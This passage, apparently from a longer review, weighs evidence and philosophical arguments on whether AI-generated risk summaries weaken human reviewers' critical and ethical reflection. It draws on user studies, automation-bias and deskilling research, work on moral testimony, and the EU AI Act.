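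RiskLens users did challenge its output, however. The participant with the gut feeling complained that one generated scenario seemed "a little bit disconnected" from the incident behind it. Another pointed out that a case about using personal data without permission wouldn't apply to a company whose users had already given informed consent. Reviewers ought to make checks like these, which show that people can use generated material without simply accepting it. The conditions favoured such scrutiny, though, because sessions lasted up to two hours and participants were asked to give feedback on the system.

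### How much reflection was there to displace?

Defenders of risk summaries can grant that nobody has properly tested them against unaided review, but reply that unaided review rarely happens. Most developers write no risk section. If they weren't already reflecting on risks, a summary can't displace their reflection, and any reflection it prompts is a gain.

The studies offer some support for the idea that people review risks better with automated help. The developers who helped design RiskRAG said that they usually concentrate on the technical parts of a model's documentation and often overlook the risk sections, and that the risk content they saw during the sessions inspired them. One RiskLens user had never consciously assessed risks before. The reviewers who had only Google Docs ran out of ideas after finding about two harmful choices each, so a tool would have little of their own thinking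 to displace.

Still, a section missing from a model card is poor evidence that the developer didn't think about it. Many people who upload a model to Hugging Face are sharing an experiment and have no particular use in mind, so they have no specific risks to consider. The hiring developer's company, however, is about to apply the model to real people, and she might think hard about that without publishing her thoughts. Model cards therefore provide little evidence of what happens in a risk review.

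The workshops also suggest that people have more to say about risks than their documentation implies. Without any AI, 14 people in three teams came up with 80 risks and 54 remedies for the companion chatbot. Most had probably not been thinking about companion chatbots beforehand, but the researchers gave them a room, a method and an afternoon to discuss the subject. If developers seldom reflect on risks at work, it may be because nobody sets aside time for it, and a company that can produce a summary in a minute has less reason to do so.

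*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* describes an abundance of templates and frameworks for assessing AI systems, and developers have mostly ignored them. They may ignore risk summaries too, in which case the summaries would do neither harm nor good. But vivid examples may engage people who find checklists boring, which was the hope behind AHA! and Farsight.

The reply therefore works well for people like Meera, whose start-up would have launched its hiring tool with no review, but not for Ruth, who would have spent a day on her review. None of these studies set out to recruit people with Ruth's experience. The participants were developers, designers, media professionals, researchers and students, and Wu and colleagues said they didn't expect a background in responsible AI. So the evidence comes mostly from people with little reviewing habit to lose, and very little of it comes from experienced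 reviewers, who have the most to lose.

Legal requirements may be making automated risk summaries more likely to displace human thinking. Govers and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act makes systematic risk assessment compulsory for some AI systems. Where the law requires a review, a company that doesn't use a summary must have someone think through the risks instead.

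## Whether relying on automated drafts weakens critical thinking

A company that has to assess every use of AI could rely on generated summaries for years. According to the displacement argument, judgement weakens when people use it less, so any damage would build up over those years.

Thinking less about one task is different from losing the ability to think it through. Ruth, the experienced reviewer who signed a summary without noticing what it left out, thought less that day. To find out whether she had also lost any skill, she would have to review another model without a summary. If she did that as well as ever, the summary would have done no lasting harm. The evidence on whether people think less and whether they lose skill comes from other kinds of work, such as office tasks, shopping and medicine.

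### What workers report about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. For each task, they also rated their confidence, from 1 to 5, that the AI could do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

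People who had more confidence in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds, so someone with a 60% chance of reporting it would have about a 43% chance if their confidence were one point higher. Each extra point of confidence in themselves raised the odds by about 30%. General trust in AI made no significant difference, perhaps because task-specific confidence already accounted for it.

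If the same pattern holds in risk reviews, a developer who knows a lot about hiring would still think critically about the summary, while one who assumed the summary was good would not. But the survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. People may be most confident in AI for easy tasks, and 55 participants mentioned tasks that seemed too trivial for critical thinking, such as writing social media posts. The effect could also run the other way, since someone who checks an answer carefully and finds mistakes will become less confident in the AI. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused making less effort with thinking less critically.

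The reasons participants gave may be more useful. Forty-four said they lacked time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Eleven said critical thinking wasn't part of their role. One of them wrote marketing campaigns and left the checking to another part of the team. The same could easily happen with a risk summary if the developer assumes the risk officer will check it and the risk officer assumes the developer already has.

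The most common reason for thinking critically was fear of a bad outcome, which 116 participants mentioned. A pharmacist double-checked her training records because mistakes could lead to suspension. The hiring developer has less to fear from a careless review, because most of the harm would fall on applicants she will never meet.

### An experiment with time and access

Researchers can avoid the problems of self-reports by randomly choosing who gets the AI and scoring the work. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) did this with 393 people recruited online. Each played a city council member deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the local water. The company would deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a leaked estimate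 of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and a largely irrelevant interview with the company's founder. They had to write an essay explaining their decision.

Some had 10 minutes, which pilot studies had shown to be too short, and others had 30. Zhi and colleagues also varied when participants could use a chatbot that had all seven documents: only in the first third of the time, throughout, only in the last third, or never. An essay gained a point for each valid argument from the documents, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a document was. It lost a point for each fabrication, repeated argument or writing error. These were the average scores:

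| Time | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People did best with the chatbot from the start when they had 10 minutes, but when they had 30 minutes they did best if they began without it.

In the 10-minute condition, the groups with early or continuous access did significantly better than the group with late access, but not significantly better than the group with no chatbot. In the 30-minute condition, no two groups' averages differed significantly. The 1.25-point gap between early access and no chatbot was about twice its standard error, which suggests a difference but is not enough to establish one when several groups are being compared.

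The clearer result is that people gained more from the extra 20 minutes if they had no chatbot (3.0 points) or late access (3.9) than if they had continuous access (1.2) or early access (0.7). This interaction between time and access was highly significant, although it explains only about 5% of the variation not explained by the other factors.

Zhi and colleagues' records may explain why the extra time helped people who started with the chatbot so little. In the 30-minute groups, people with continuous access looked at an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those without it. They also remembered less, scoring 2.0 out of 7 for recalling the documents' main ideas, compared with 3.0 for people without the chatbot. They correctly judged how trustworthy a document was 34% of the time, compared with 44%. The differences in recall and in judging trustworthiness were both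 significant.

Most people who had the chatbot from the start used it to summarise documents or clarify points, which is close to what a risk summary does, and didn't ask it to make the decision. Even so, those with 30 minutes offered hardly any more arguments of their own (ones the chatbot had not given them) than those with 10. Among people who started without the chatbot, the extra time added about two.

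Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups. People may therefore think less without realising it, which is another reason to be careful with Lee and colleagues' survey.

The one clear benefit of late access was that, with 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote significantly less one-sided essays than people who never had it. Both groups gave about the same number of arguments. Eight people in the late-access group had argued only against the company's offer before getting the chatbot, then added an average of about two arguments in its favour. Daniel worked in much the same way, writing down six risks before opening the summary.

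This experiment is fairly close to a risk review, because participants had to weigh conflicting documents about a public harm and defend a decision. But they got credit only for arguments that were in the documents, so their scores can't show whether the chatbot made them worse at imagining harms the documents didn't mention. The participants were also online workers doing one task in one session. A stronger model than the GPT-4o they used might have supplied better arguments, or led them to rely on it more.

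The 10-minute results challenge critics of risk summaries. If a company allows only 10 minutes for a review, a summary at the start may well leave the reviewer with more to say. This is compatible with the workshop participant's remark that a rushed team became less critical of the AI, because the essay score mostly counts arguments and is a poor measure of how carefully people examined the chatbot's output.

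### How summaries influence opinions

A summary can also affect which conclusion people reach. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary emphasising benefits, some had one emphasising harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes towards the side they emphasised by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take an average person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

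When the two kinds of summary were considered separately, only those about harms significantly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported. However, the difference between the two kinds was not itself significant. Summaries at the top of the page also changed attitudes more than those in the middle.

A developer who reads in a summary that a model marks down non-native speakers should think worse of the model, if the claim is true. The worry is that the warning's position and wording may also influence her opinion.

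Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *First Impressions* that the order in which people read things also matters. They asked 278 people to judge four products from Amazon. Participants read a product's description, then either an AI summary of customers' reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and finally whichever they hadn't yet seen, giving their opinion after each stage. The researchers had edited some real summaries to reverse their meaning, so that the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted.

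Whichever source people read first anchored their opinion. Reviews could still change an opinion formed from the summary, but a summary read second had much less influence. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Participants also said the reviews were more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

This is partly reassuring for a risk reviewer, because it suggests that reading the original incident reports could correct a first impression from a summary. But she would have to look the reports up first, whereas participants in the experiment already had the reviews of a dog leash or some garbage bags in front of them.

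The format of a summary may also affect people's opinions. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of summary on 144 people reading simulated online discussions. Showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers conform more to the majority. A written summary of the discussion made polarised arguments seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. A risk summary that gives one line to every risk might similarly make a serious disagreement between experts look like two ordinary entries, though the experiment did not involve reviewing risks.

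People's work can improve even as their thinking narrows. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments on simulated social media that people wrote better comments after seeing AI summaries. They also took less part in the discussions, and what they wrote was more similar to the summaries. If risk reviews followed the same pattern, each review might improve while reviewers at different companies increasingly listed the same risks.

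### Following the machine into mistakes

Most of these experiments on opinion had no right answers. Automation bias is easier to study in medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice on purpose and count the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how doctors perform with AI. In studies of people reading medical images, accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong or when it missed a cancer. In another trial, a model's wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

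A cancer that software fails to flag is the closest parallel to a risk that a summary leaves out. In both cases, the person has the original material and could find the problem, but seems less likely to do so when the machine hasn't pointed it out. Risk reviewers may be more vulnerable in one respect, because a doctor still has to look at the scan, while Ruth could sign the summary without opening any of the documents behind it.

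But doctors don't always follow AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. That difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would presumably have done much better if they had accepted everything it suggested. People can therefore also rely too little on a good tool, which in a risk review would mean ignoring real risks on the AI's list.

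Sánchez found clearer benefits when AI pointed out something specific, such as a possible cancer on a mammogram, than when it helped with open-ended diagnosis. A risk review is more like open-ended diagnosis, because a group of people missing from a document can't be highlighted in it. But the evidence on open-ended reasoning comes from one trial using written cases, and Sánchez warns that most studies showing harm are small or not randomised.

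### Skill after the AI is gone

Even if people perform much worse when given bad advice, that doesn't show they have lost a skill. To explain how skills might be lost, Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when machines do routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice they need to handle exceptions well. A company could create this problem by using automated summaries for systems that seem harmless and asking its staff to review only the alarming ones.

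To test this, researchers need to measure how well people work without AI before and after a period of using it. They can do so for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, because clinics record what doctors find. During the exam, AI systems point out possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer.

A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas, a type of polyp, less often after AI became routine. According to Sánchez, their detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of colonoscopies to 22.4%.

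The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they had become less skilled. Or they may have kept their skills but paid less attention on days without AI. Their workload or procedures could also have changed during the same period, or the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Researchers can adjust only for differences between patients that they have recorded.

Differences between patients can have a large effect on polyp detection rates. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers three Norwegian clinics. Before and during the use of AI, doctors there found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of follow-up examinations of people with a history of polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of examinations prompted by symptoms. If examinations prompted by symptoms replaced 20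 follow-ups in every 100 examinations, the overall rate would fall by about five percentage points without any change in the doctors' skill.

Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to look for lasting effects. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of that size.

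| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their detection rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but this difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. Doctors who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change significantly in any phase. So the trial found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

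However, this result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends to a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in the 2025 study. Since AI hadn't improved their results, they may not have relied on it much. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, so that group's result comes mainly from the other four. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss among the less experienced doctors, although time since their first colonoscopy in the trial made no significant difference to how often they found polyps.

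Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether these doctors lose skill, and they apply only loosely to risk reviews. Looking for polyps is a visual task that a doctor may repeat hundreds of times a year. A risk reviewer might do one review a month, each on a different kind of system, and rarely find out what she missed. She may have less practised skill to lose, but each review she skips would be a larger share of her practice.

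Software development is closer to the hiring developer's own job. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, most of whom described language models as a useful part of their routine. Some turned to a model before reading the documentation or asking a colleague, but they generally still checked its output. The researchers did not test how well anyone worked without a model, so the survey shows dependence in the everyday sense but not a loss of skill.

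Asking a model first could still affect a risk review. A developer who asks only the summary tool won't talk to the recruiter who might have told her that many good applicants have gaps in their CVs.

### Checking as a different kind of thinking

Defenders of AI tools can reply that people who use them shift their mental effort to other tasks rather than stop thinking. Lee and colleagues' survey gives this some support. Participants compared the effort of six kinds of thinking with and without AI. They reported less effort in about 70 to 80% of cases, and more in only 4 or 5%, for recalling, understanding, applying, analysing and combining information. For evaluating information, they reported less effort in 55% of cases and more in 16%. Many described spending less time gathering information and more time verifying it, fitting it to their needs and supervising the AI.

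Heavy use of AI can also go together with careful checking. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire on whether people verify AI output, try to understand how the models work and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. Across six studies with 1,341 participants in total, people with higher scores used AI more often and checked its output in more ways. They were also better at telling true statements from false ones when they used a chatbot.

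These are correlations, so they don't show that using AI makes people think more critically. People who are good at checking may use AI more because they feel able to catch its mistakes. But the results are evidence against the idea that frequent users are generally careless.

People reviewing a risk summary usually start from what is on the page. A developer who verifies all eight risks in a summary can discover that two don't apply, but she won't necessarily think of a ninth that the summary missed. If her effort moves from finding risks to checking them, she could become very good at spotting false risks while getting less practice at noticing missing ones. In the experiment with the water contamination documents, people who started with the chatbot added few arguments of their own even when they had time, which hints at this problem.

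People may also learn from good examples. Thirteen participants in Lee and colleagues' survey said they thought critically because they wanted to improve their skills. One studied the AI's corrections to an important email and found that his later emails needed fewer. Similarly, after reading ten summaries, Meera, whose start-up had no review process, might think of non-native speakers without being reminded. She would be less likely to learn about the kinds of harm summaries usually leave out.

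Whether people learn may depend on what they do before they see the answer. Zhi and colleagues cite a study of maths students, who benefited most from a language model's explanations if they had first attempted the problems. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, had help while they were searching and showed no lasting improvement. Doctors who are shown where a polyp is may not learn how to search for one. A risk summary explains its entries, so a reader could learn more from it than from a marked polyp, though this is a guess.

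The studies of RiskRAG, AI LEGO, RiskLens and the impact-assessment workshops did not follow working risk reviewers over months or years, so they can't show whether regular use of summaries weakens or strengthens judgement. Lee and colleagues call for studies that track people's AI use and critical thinking over time. Such a study of risk reviewers would need many participants. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 35%. At one review a month each, about 57 reviewers would need a year to produce that many reviews for one phase. Researchers could manage with fewer if they graded each review on a scale instead of recording only whether the reviewer found a particular risk, but they would still have to persuade companies to withdraw the summaries for a while.

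## Whether ethical reflection can be handed over at all

A risk summary might correctly list every way a hiring tool could harm applicants, and the tool's developer might still sign it without thinking about it. According to the displacement argument, this loses something that even a perfect list can't replace. If that is wrong, the only problem with risk summaries is that they aren't good enough yet, and better models will eventually fix it.

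A perfect list of risks wouldn't make the decision for her, since someone still has to decide whether faster hiring is worth some unfair rejections. But a program could recommend an answer to that too, as IBM's system recommends a model. So the question of whether ethical reflection can be handed over applies to weighing risks and deciding what to do, as well as to noticing them.

### Skill and practice

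In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) argued that automated weapons could cause moral deskilling among soldiers. She builds on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from an honest person, until she can see for herself whom to tell, when and how much. Vallor calls this practical knowledge moral skill. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but well-meaning people who lack it will often get things wrong. If machines take over the situations in which people would have practised, they may never develop the skill.

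A perfect list would prevent many of those wrong results. But Vallor also values moral skill for its own sake, and compares it with handicraft. It would be sad if people could no longer make beautiful and useful things, even if machines supplied them all, and Vallor thinks moral skill has far greater intrinsic value. Vallor (2014) extended the argument to new media and social robots in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*.

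A further, practical worry is who could recognise a perfect list. Vallor, quoted in *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023), holds that a supervisor "must have more experience and practical wisdom than the supervisee", and asks what human supervisors of autonomous weapons would have to offer. A risk officer who had only ever read summaries would be in a similar position.

Defenders of automation reply that reviewers can spend the time they save on harder cases. Vallor accepts that this can happen. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying and left them with more demanding work, so whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it. A company could have a program review its tenth customer-service chatbot and give Ruth, the experienced reviewer, a week for the hiring tool. That might meet the standard in Vallor (2017), *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, which accepts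 automation only when it is used to support the growth of human wisdom.

But people may not use the time as the company intends. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, reviews research on aircraft cockpits and concludes that more free time doesn't necessarily lead to high-level judgement. Pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases. Newcomers also lose the easy cases they would normally learn on. People like Meera then never get the chance to acquire the skill, which the ethicist Charles Ess calls "no-skilling".

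Hovd instead replies that people bring moral skill with them from the rest of their lives. One of Vallor's examples of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who tried to stop the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam by landing between fleeing villagers and advancing troops. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and opposed racism, and was active in his church and the Boy Scouts. If soldiers could learn right from wrong only in war, few modern soldiers would see enough of it to learn, and civilians would have no basis for judging an army.

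This is convincing when it comes to caring about applicants. A developer who has looked after a sick parent doesn't need ten risk reviews to see why it is wrong to mark applicants down for a gap in employment. But she may need them to suspect that a model is doing so. Hovd accepts that new situations can require new practical skills, and the evidence on dental students in Jordan's review suggests that noticing such problems is one of them.

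Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what an institution can do than by changing its members' characters. If a company replaces its review meeting with a generated document, its staff might remain just as decent but lose the occasion on which one of them would have objected.

If Vallor is right, reviewers need enough practice at ethical reflection to learn the skill and keep it, but that doesn't mean somebody must reflect on every review. Nobody has measured how much practice risk reviewers need.

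### Knowing why a risk matters

Philosophers have long debated moral testimony, which means believing a moral claim because someone else says so. Suppose someone wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Few people would object if she took a knowledgeable friend's word that animals can suffer. It seems odder for her to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong and not consider the question further, even if the friend is right.

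Alison Hills gave an influential explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). As Hills (2013) restates it in *Moral Testimony*, the person may gain moral knowledge, but not moral understanding, which is a set of abilities that usually takes practice to acquire. Take the claim that the hiring tool is unfair because it marks down gaps in employment, when gaps often come from illness or caring and reveal little about how well someone would work. A developer who understands why it is unfair can generally:

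1. follow another person's explanation of why it is unfair;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out that the tool is unfair when she learns only what it does to people with gaps;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for example when she learns that a model favours applicants who answer interview questions quickly, which puts people who stammer at a disadvantage;
5. give the right reason when she learns only that the tool is unfair;
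6. give the right reason in the similar case too.

A reviewer who picked up the phrase "penalises gaps in employment" from a summary might have only the first ability. She could name the risk in a meeting, but not explain why it mattered or recognise the problem with the timed interview. Hills discusses a similar character, whom the philosopher Karen Jones calls Peter. He sincerely opposes sexism but can recognise only blatant cases.

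Jones concludes that Peter should take women's word for it when they call a man sexist. Hills agrees that some people's own judgement is so poor that they do better to follow reliable advice. So a reviewer's lack of understanding may be a reason to give her a summary, and is not a reason to take it away. A blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), argues against Hills that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that people don't necessarily understand more if they ignore reliable testimony.

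One of Hills's reasons for valuing understanding is that it helps people judge correctly in other circumstances. Even if the list is perfect for the hiring tool, it doesn't cover what to do when a rejected applicant phones and asks for a second look.

The other reason is moral worth. In Kant's example, two shopkeepers give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds that someone who gives correct change only because she was told to does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right. A developer who adds a safeguard only because a summary rated the risk "High" is in the same position. The applicants get the same safeguard either way, so this reason will matter little to anyone who cares only about what happens to them.

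Hills's objection also applies to only part of a summary. Much of a summary is factual, and trusting its claim that a model gives lower scores to CVs with gaps is like trusting the friend about animal suffering. Hills is mainly concerned with "pure" testimony, which comes without reasons, whereas RiskRAG attaches a short explanation to each risk. The moral content is mostly in words such as "unfair" and in the ratings and the ranking, and a rating of "Medium" given without reasons is fairly close to pure moral testimony.

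Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that there is nothing wrong in general with relying on other people's moral judgement. People often ask for moral advice. A couple planning a wedding, for example, might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer parents. They have good reason to rely on the friend, because their own interests may bias them. The friend may also be better at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing a great many of them. Relying on an experienced colleague can be a way of learning to read them.

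Both reasons could apply to the hiring developer, who wants her tool to launch and has seen few such tools go wrong. Sliwa adds that reflecting further after taking advice can make matters worse, since a biased person may talk herself out of the advice. A developer who learned from a summary that her tool was unfair to carers, and then kept thinking about it, might come up with an excuse. The displacement argument tends to assume that more reflection is better, which might not be true in her case.

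Sliwa has other explanations for the cases that do seem wrong. Sometimes the person shouldn't have needed to ask, like a man who phones a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit. Sometimes the motive is bad, as when a woman consults her mother about every hard choice so that she can blame her afterwards. And sometimes the question is controversial. The owner of a painting that may or may not be a Monet can't settle the question by trusting one expert when equally distinguished experts disagree.

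The point about controversy is a problem for severity ratings, because MIT's two experts agreed only modestly on them. So although Sliwa's view is the most favourable to risk summaries, it gives much stronger support for trusting a summary's claim that a tool harms carers than for trusting its claim that this harm matters less than a privacy risk.

Sliwa also does not think that people should believe whatever a reliable source tells them. If a trusted doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient ought to check that advice against everything else she knows. On this view, too, a developer who signs without thinking has done something wrong.

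Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If so, an applicant who has been through an unfair rejection may understand something that a developer who can recite all the reasons doesn't. The developer won't get that understanding from a summary or from thinking alone at her desk.

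### What completing an assessment does to the assessor

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* provides some early evidence on whether completing an impact assessment changes how people think. In the paper's March 2023 classroom study, 38 students answered the same questions before and after their teams worked through an assessment, all within an 80-minute class. When asked to pick the most urgent of seven values for their product, half chose differently the second time. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. They also assigned more responsibility for dealing with harms to machine learning experts (4.50, up from 4.24), which many of them were training to become.

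Every team completed an assessment, so there was no comparison group, and an hour's conversation about the product might have done just as much. The researchers ran no significance tests. Still, 19 students changed their rating of concern, and 15 of them became more concerned. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. (Teammates influence each other, so the real figure is probably higher.)

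The forms also influenced which harms the students thought of. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody who used the other two forms did. Several who used a US government form mentioned children, and it was the only form with a question about them. In this respect a form is rather like a summary, since its designers have already identified some of the possible harms. But the students had to answer the questions themselves, and afterwards more of them suggested specific remedies.

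IBM's Usage Governance Advisor drafts answers for assessments. If an assessment is partly meant to change the person doing it, having a program draft the answers works against that purpose, however good the answers are.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which an automated system fails and the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system rather than the person.

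One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Similarly, when an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, American reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But Airbus already knew that the type of speed sensor that had iced over was unreliable in those conditions, and had begun to replace it on other aircraft.

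The person who signs a risk summary could also become a moral crumple zone. Suppose a company gives her ten minutes for each review and makes it clear that she should approve. If the tool turns out to have rejected hundreds of carers, the company can produce her signature. But a signature is weak evidence of responsibility unless the signer had the time, the information and the authority to refuse. Ruth, by contrast, had a whole day and could have opened the documents behind the summary, so she deserves a good part of the blame.

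Operators don't always take the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Inquiries had gone on for months by the time the accidents became public, and the technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. A risk reviewer would find it harder to argue that she couldn't have known, since she could usually have checked.

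Even if the summary is perfect, someone still has to answer for the decision. The company will accept some of the risks on the list, and some of those will lead to harm. A rejected applicant may then want to know why the company thought the risk acceptable. A developer who had signed without thinking could read out the summary's reasons, but she couldn't explain why she accepted them, because she never considered whether they were good enough.

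### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026. The Act classes tools that sort job applications as high-risk. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the EU has postponed the duties for such uses by 16 months. The law firm Garrigues gives the original date as 2 August 2026 in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, so the duties should now begin on 2 December 2027.

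The maker of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks and keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires the maker to sign a declaration of conformity and thereby assume responsibility for compliance. The maker is normally a company, so this responsibility doesn't fall on the employee who signs. A company that uses the system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, but this duty covers the system in operation, not the reading of risk summaries.

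Some users must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers. To simplify these assessments, the amended Act requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template for a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool". The tool might be only an online form, or it might be a program that drafts the answers, in which case the law would be encouraging the practice that critics worry about.

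Companies that make or use AI systems must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended wording doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of it. None of these provisions requires a person to do a minimum share of the thinking behind a risk document. A company could probably satisfy the documentation rules with an accurate generated text that nobody there had thought about.

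### Delegation under conditions

Governments have long supervised experts who know more than they do. The US Congress creates agencies to make rules in fields it doesn't understand well, and courts review the agencies' decisions. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests that administrative law, which governs this arrangement, could guide the delegation of AI governance to AI systems. If that works, Vallor's requirement that a supervisor be wiser than the supervisee is too strong, because procedures can partly compensate for what the supervisor doesn't know.

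Under American law, Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency must consider the whole record, give its true reasons rather than plausible ones made up afterwards, and let people comment on rules that would affect them. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system works out the threshold at which a company should evaluate a model's risks comprehensively, and an accountable human may still need to accept or reject that threshold.

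For the hiring tool, the company would first have to decide how much weight to give unfair rejections relative to speed. A program could then apply that policy and give reasons, and applicants could comment before a manager made the decision. RiskRAG's ranking rule wouldn't qualify because it has no stated weights. IBM's system is closer because its weights for comparing models come from the company's own policy.

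The analogy has limits, and Caputo describes the analysis as preliminary. A court can overturn an agency's decision, but nobody outside a company routinely reviews its choice of hiring tool. It is also hard to know whether the reasons a language model gives are the ones that produced its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's workings and monitoring its reasoning will eventually offer better assurance than human officials can.

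In *No Walkovers*, a 2026 article for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, Rowena Rodrigues keeps more of the work with people. The article covers human rights impact assessments, which examine how the activities of a company, for example, could affect people's rights. Rodrigues says AI may help to plan the assessments, search records and analyse data, but people should define the scope and criteria, challenge the AI's output throughout, and decide whose concerns matter most. Rodrigues calls this "human-in-command" and does not accept a quick signature at the end as oversight.

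Much of Rodrigues's case depends on the faults of current AI tools, such as invented facts and missed harms, so that part wouldn't count against a perfect summary. The claim about whose concerns come first would still apply. That claim is an opinion based on a round-table discussion, not on a comparison of assessments done in different ways, but it fits Sliwa's point about controversial questions.

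This table applies the five views to risk reviews. It leaves out answering for the decision, because a program can't do that.

| | Could a program notice the harms? | Could it weigh them? | Could it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallor | Yes, if people get enough practice elsewhere | On the same condition | On the same condition |
| Hills | Yes, but the reviewer should grasp why they matter | Ideally not, unless her own judgement is poor | Ideally not, with the same exception |
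| Sliwa | Yes | Yes, where the question isn't controversial | It can advise, but she shouldn't use it to avoid responsibility |
| Caputo | Yes | Yes, under a principle that people have set | Perhaps on lesser matters |
| Rodrigues | It can help | No | No |

The premise that a better list can't make up for lost reflection is weakest when applied to noticing risks. If the list were perfect, only Vallor's view would give people much reason to keep looking for risks themselves. The premise is much stronger for weighing risks, because someone could rely on a perfect summary to find every risk in the hiring tool and still disagree with its rating of one as "Medium".

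## How to use summaries so that reviewers still think

A company can influence how much of a reviewer's thinking a summary replaces by choosing when she sees it and what she has to do with it. Researchers have proposed several safeguards and tested most of them, though usually on tasks such as trivia questions, fractions and checking drafts. Only one of these studies asked people to look for the harms of an AI system, so applying the other results to risk reviews involves some guesswork.

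### Writing a list first

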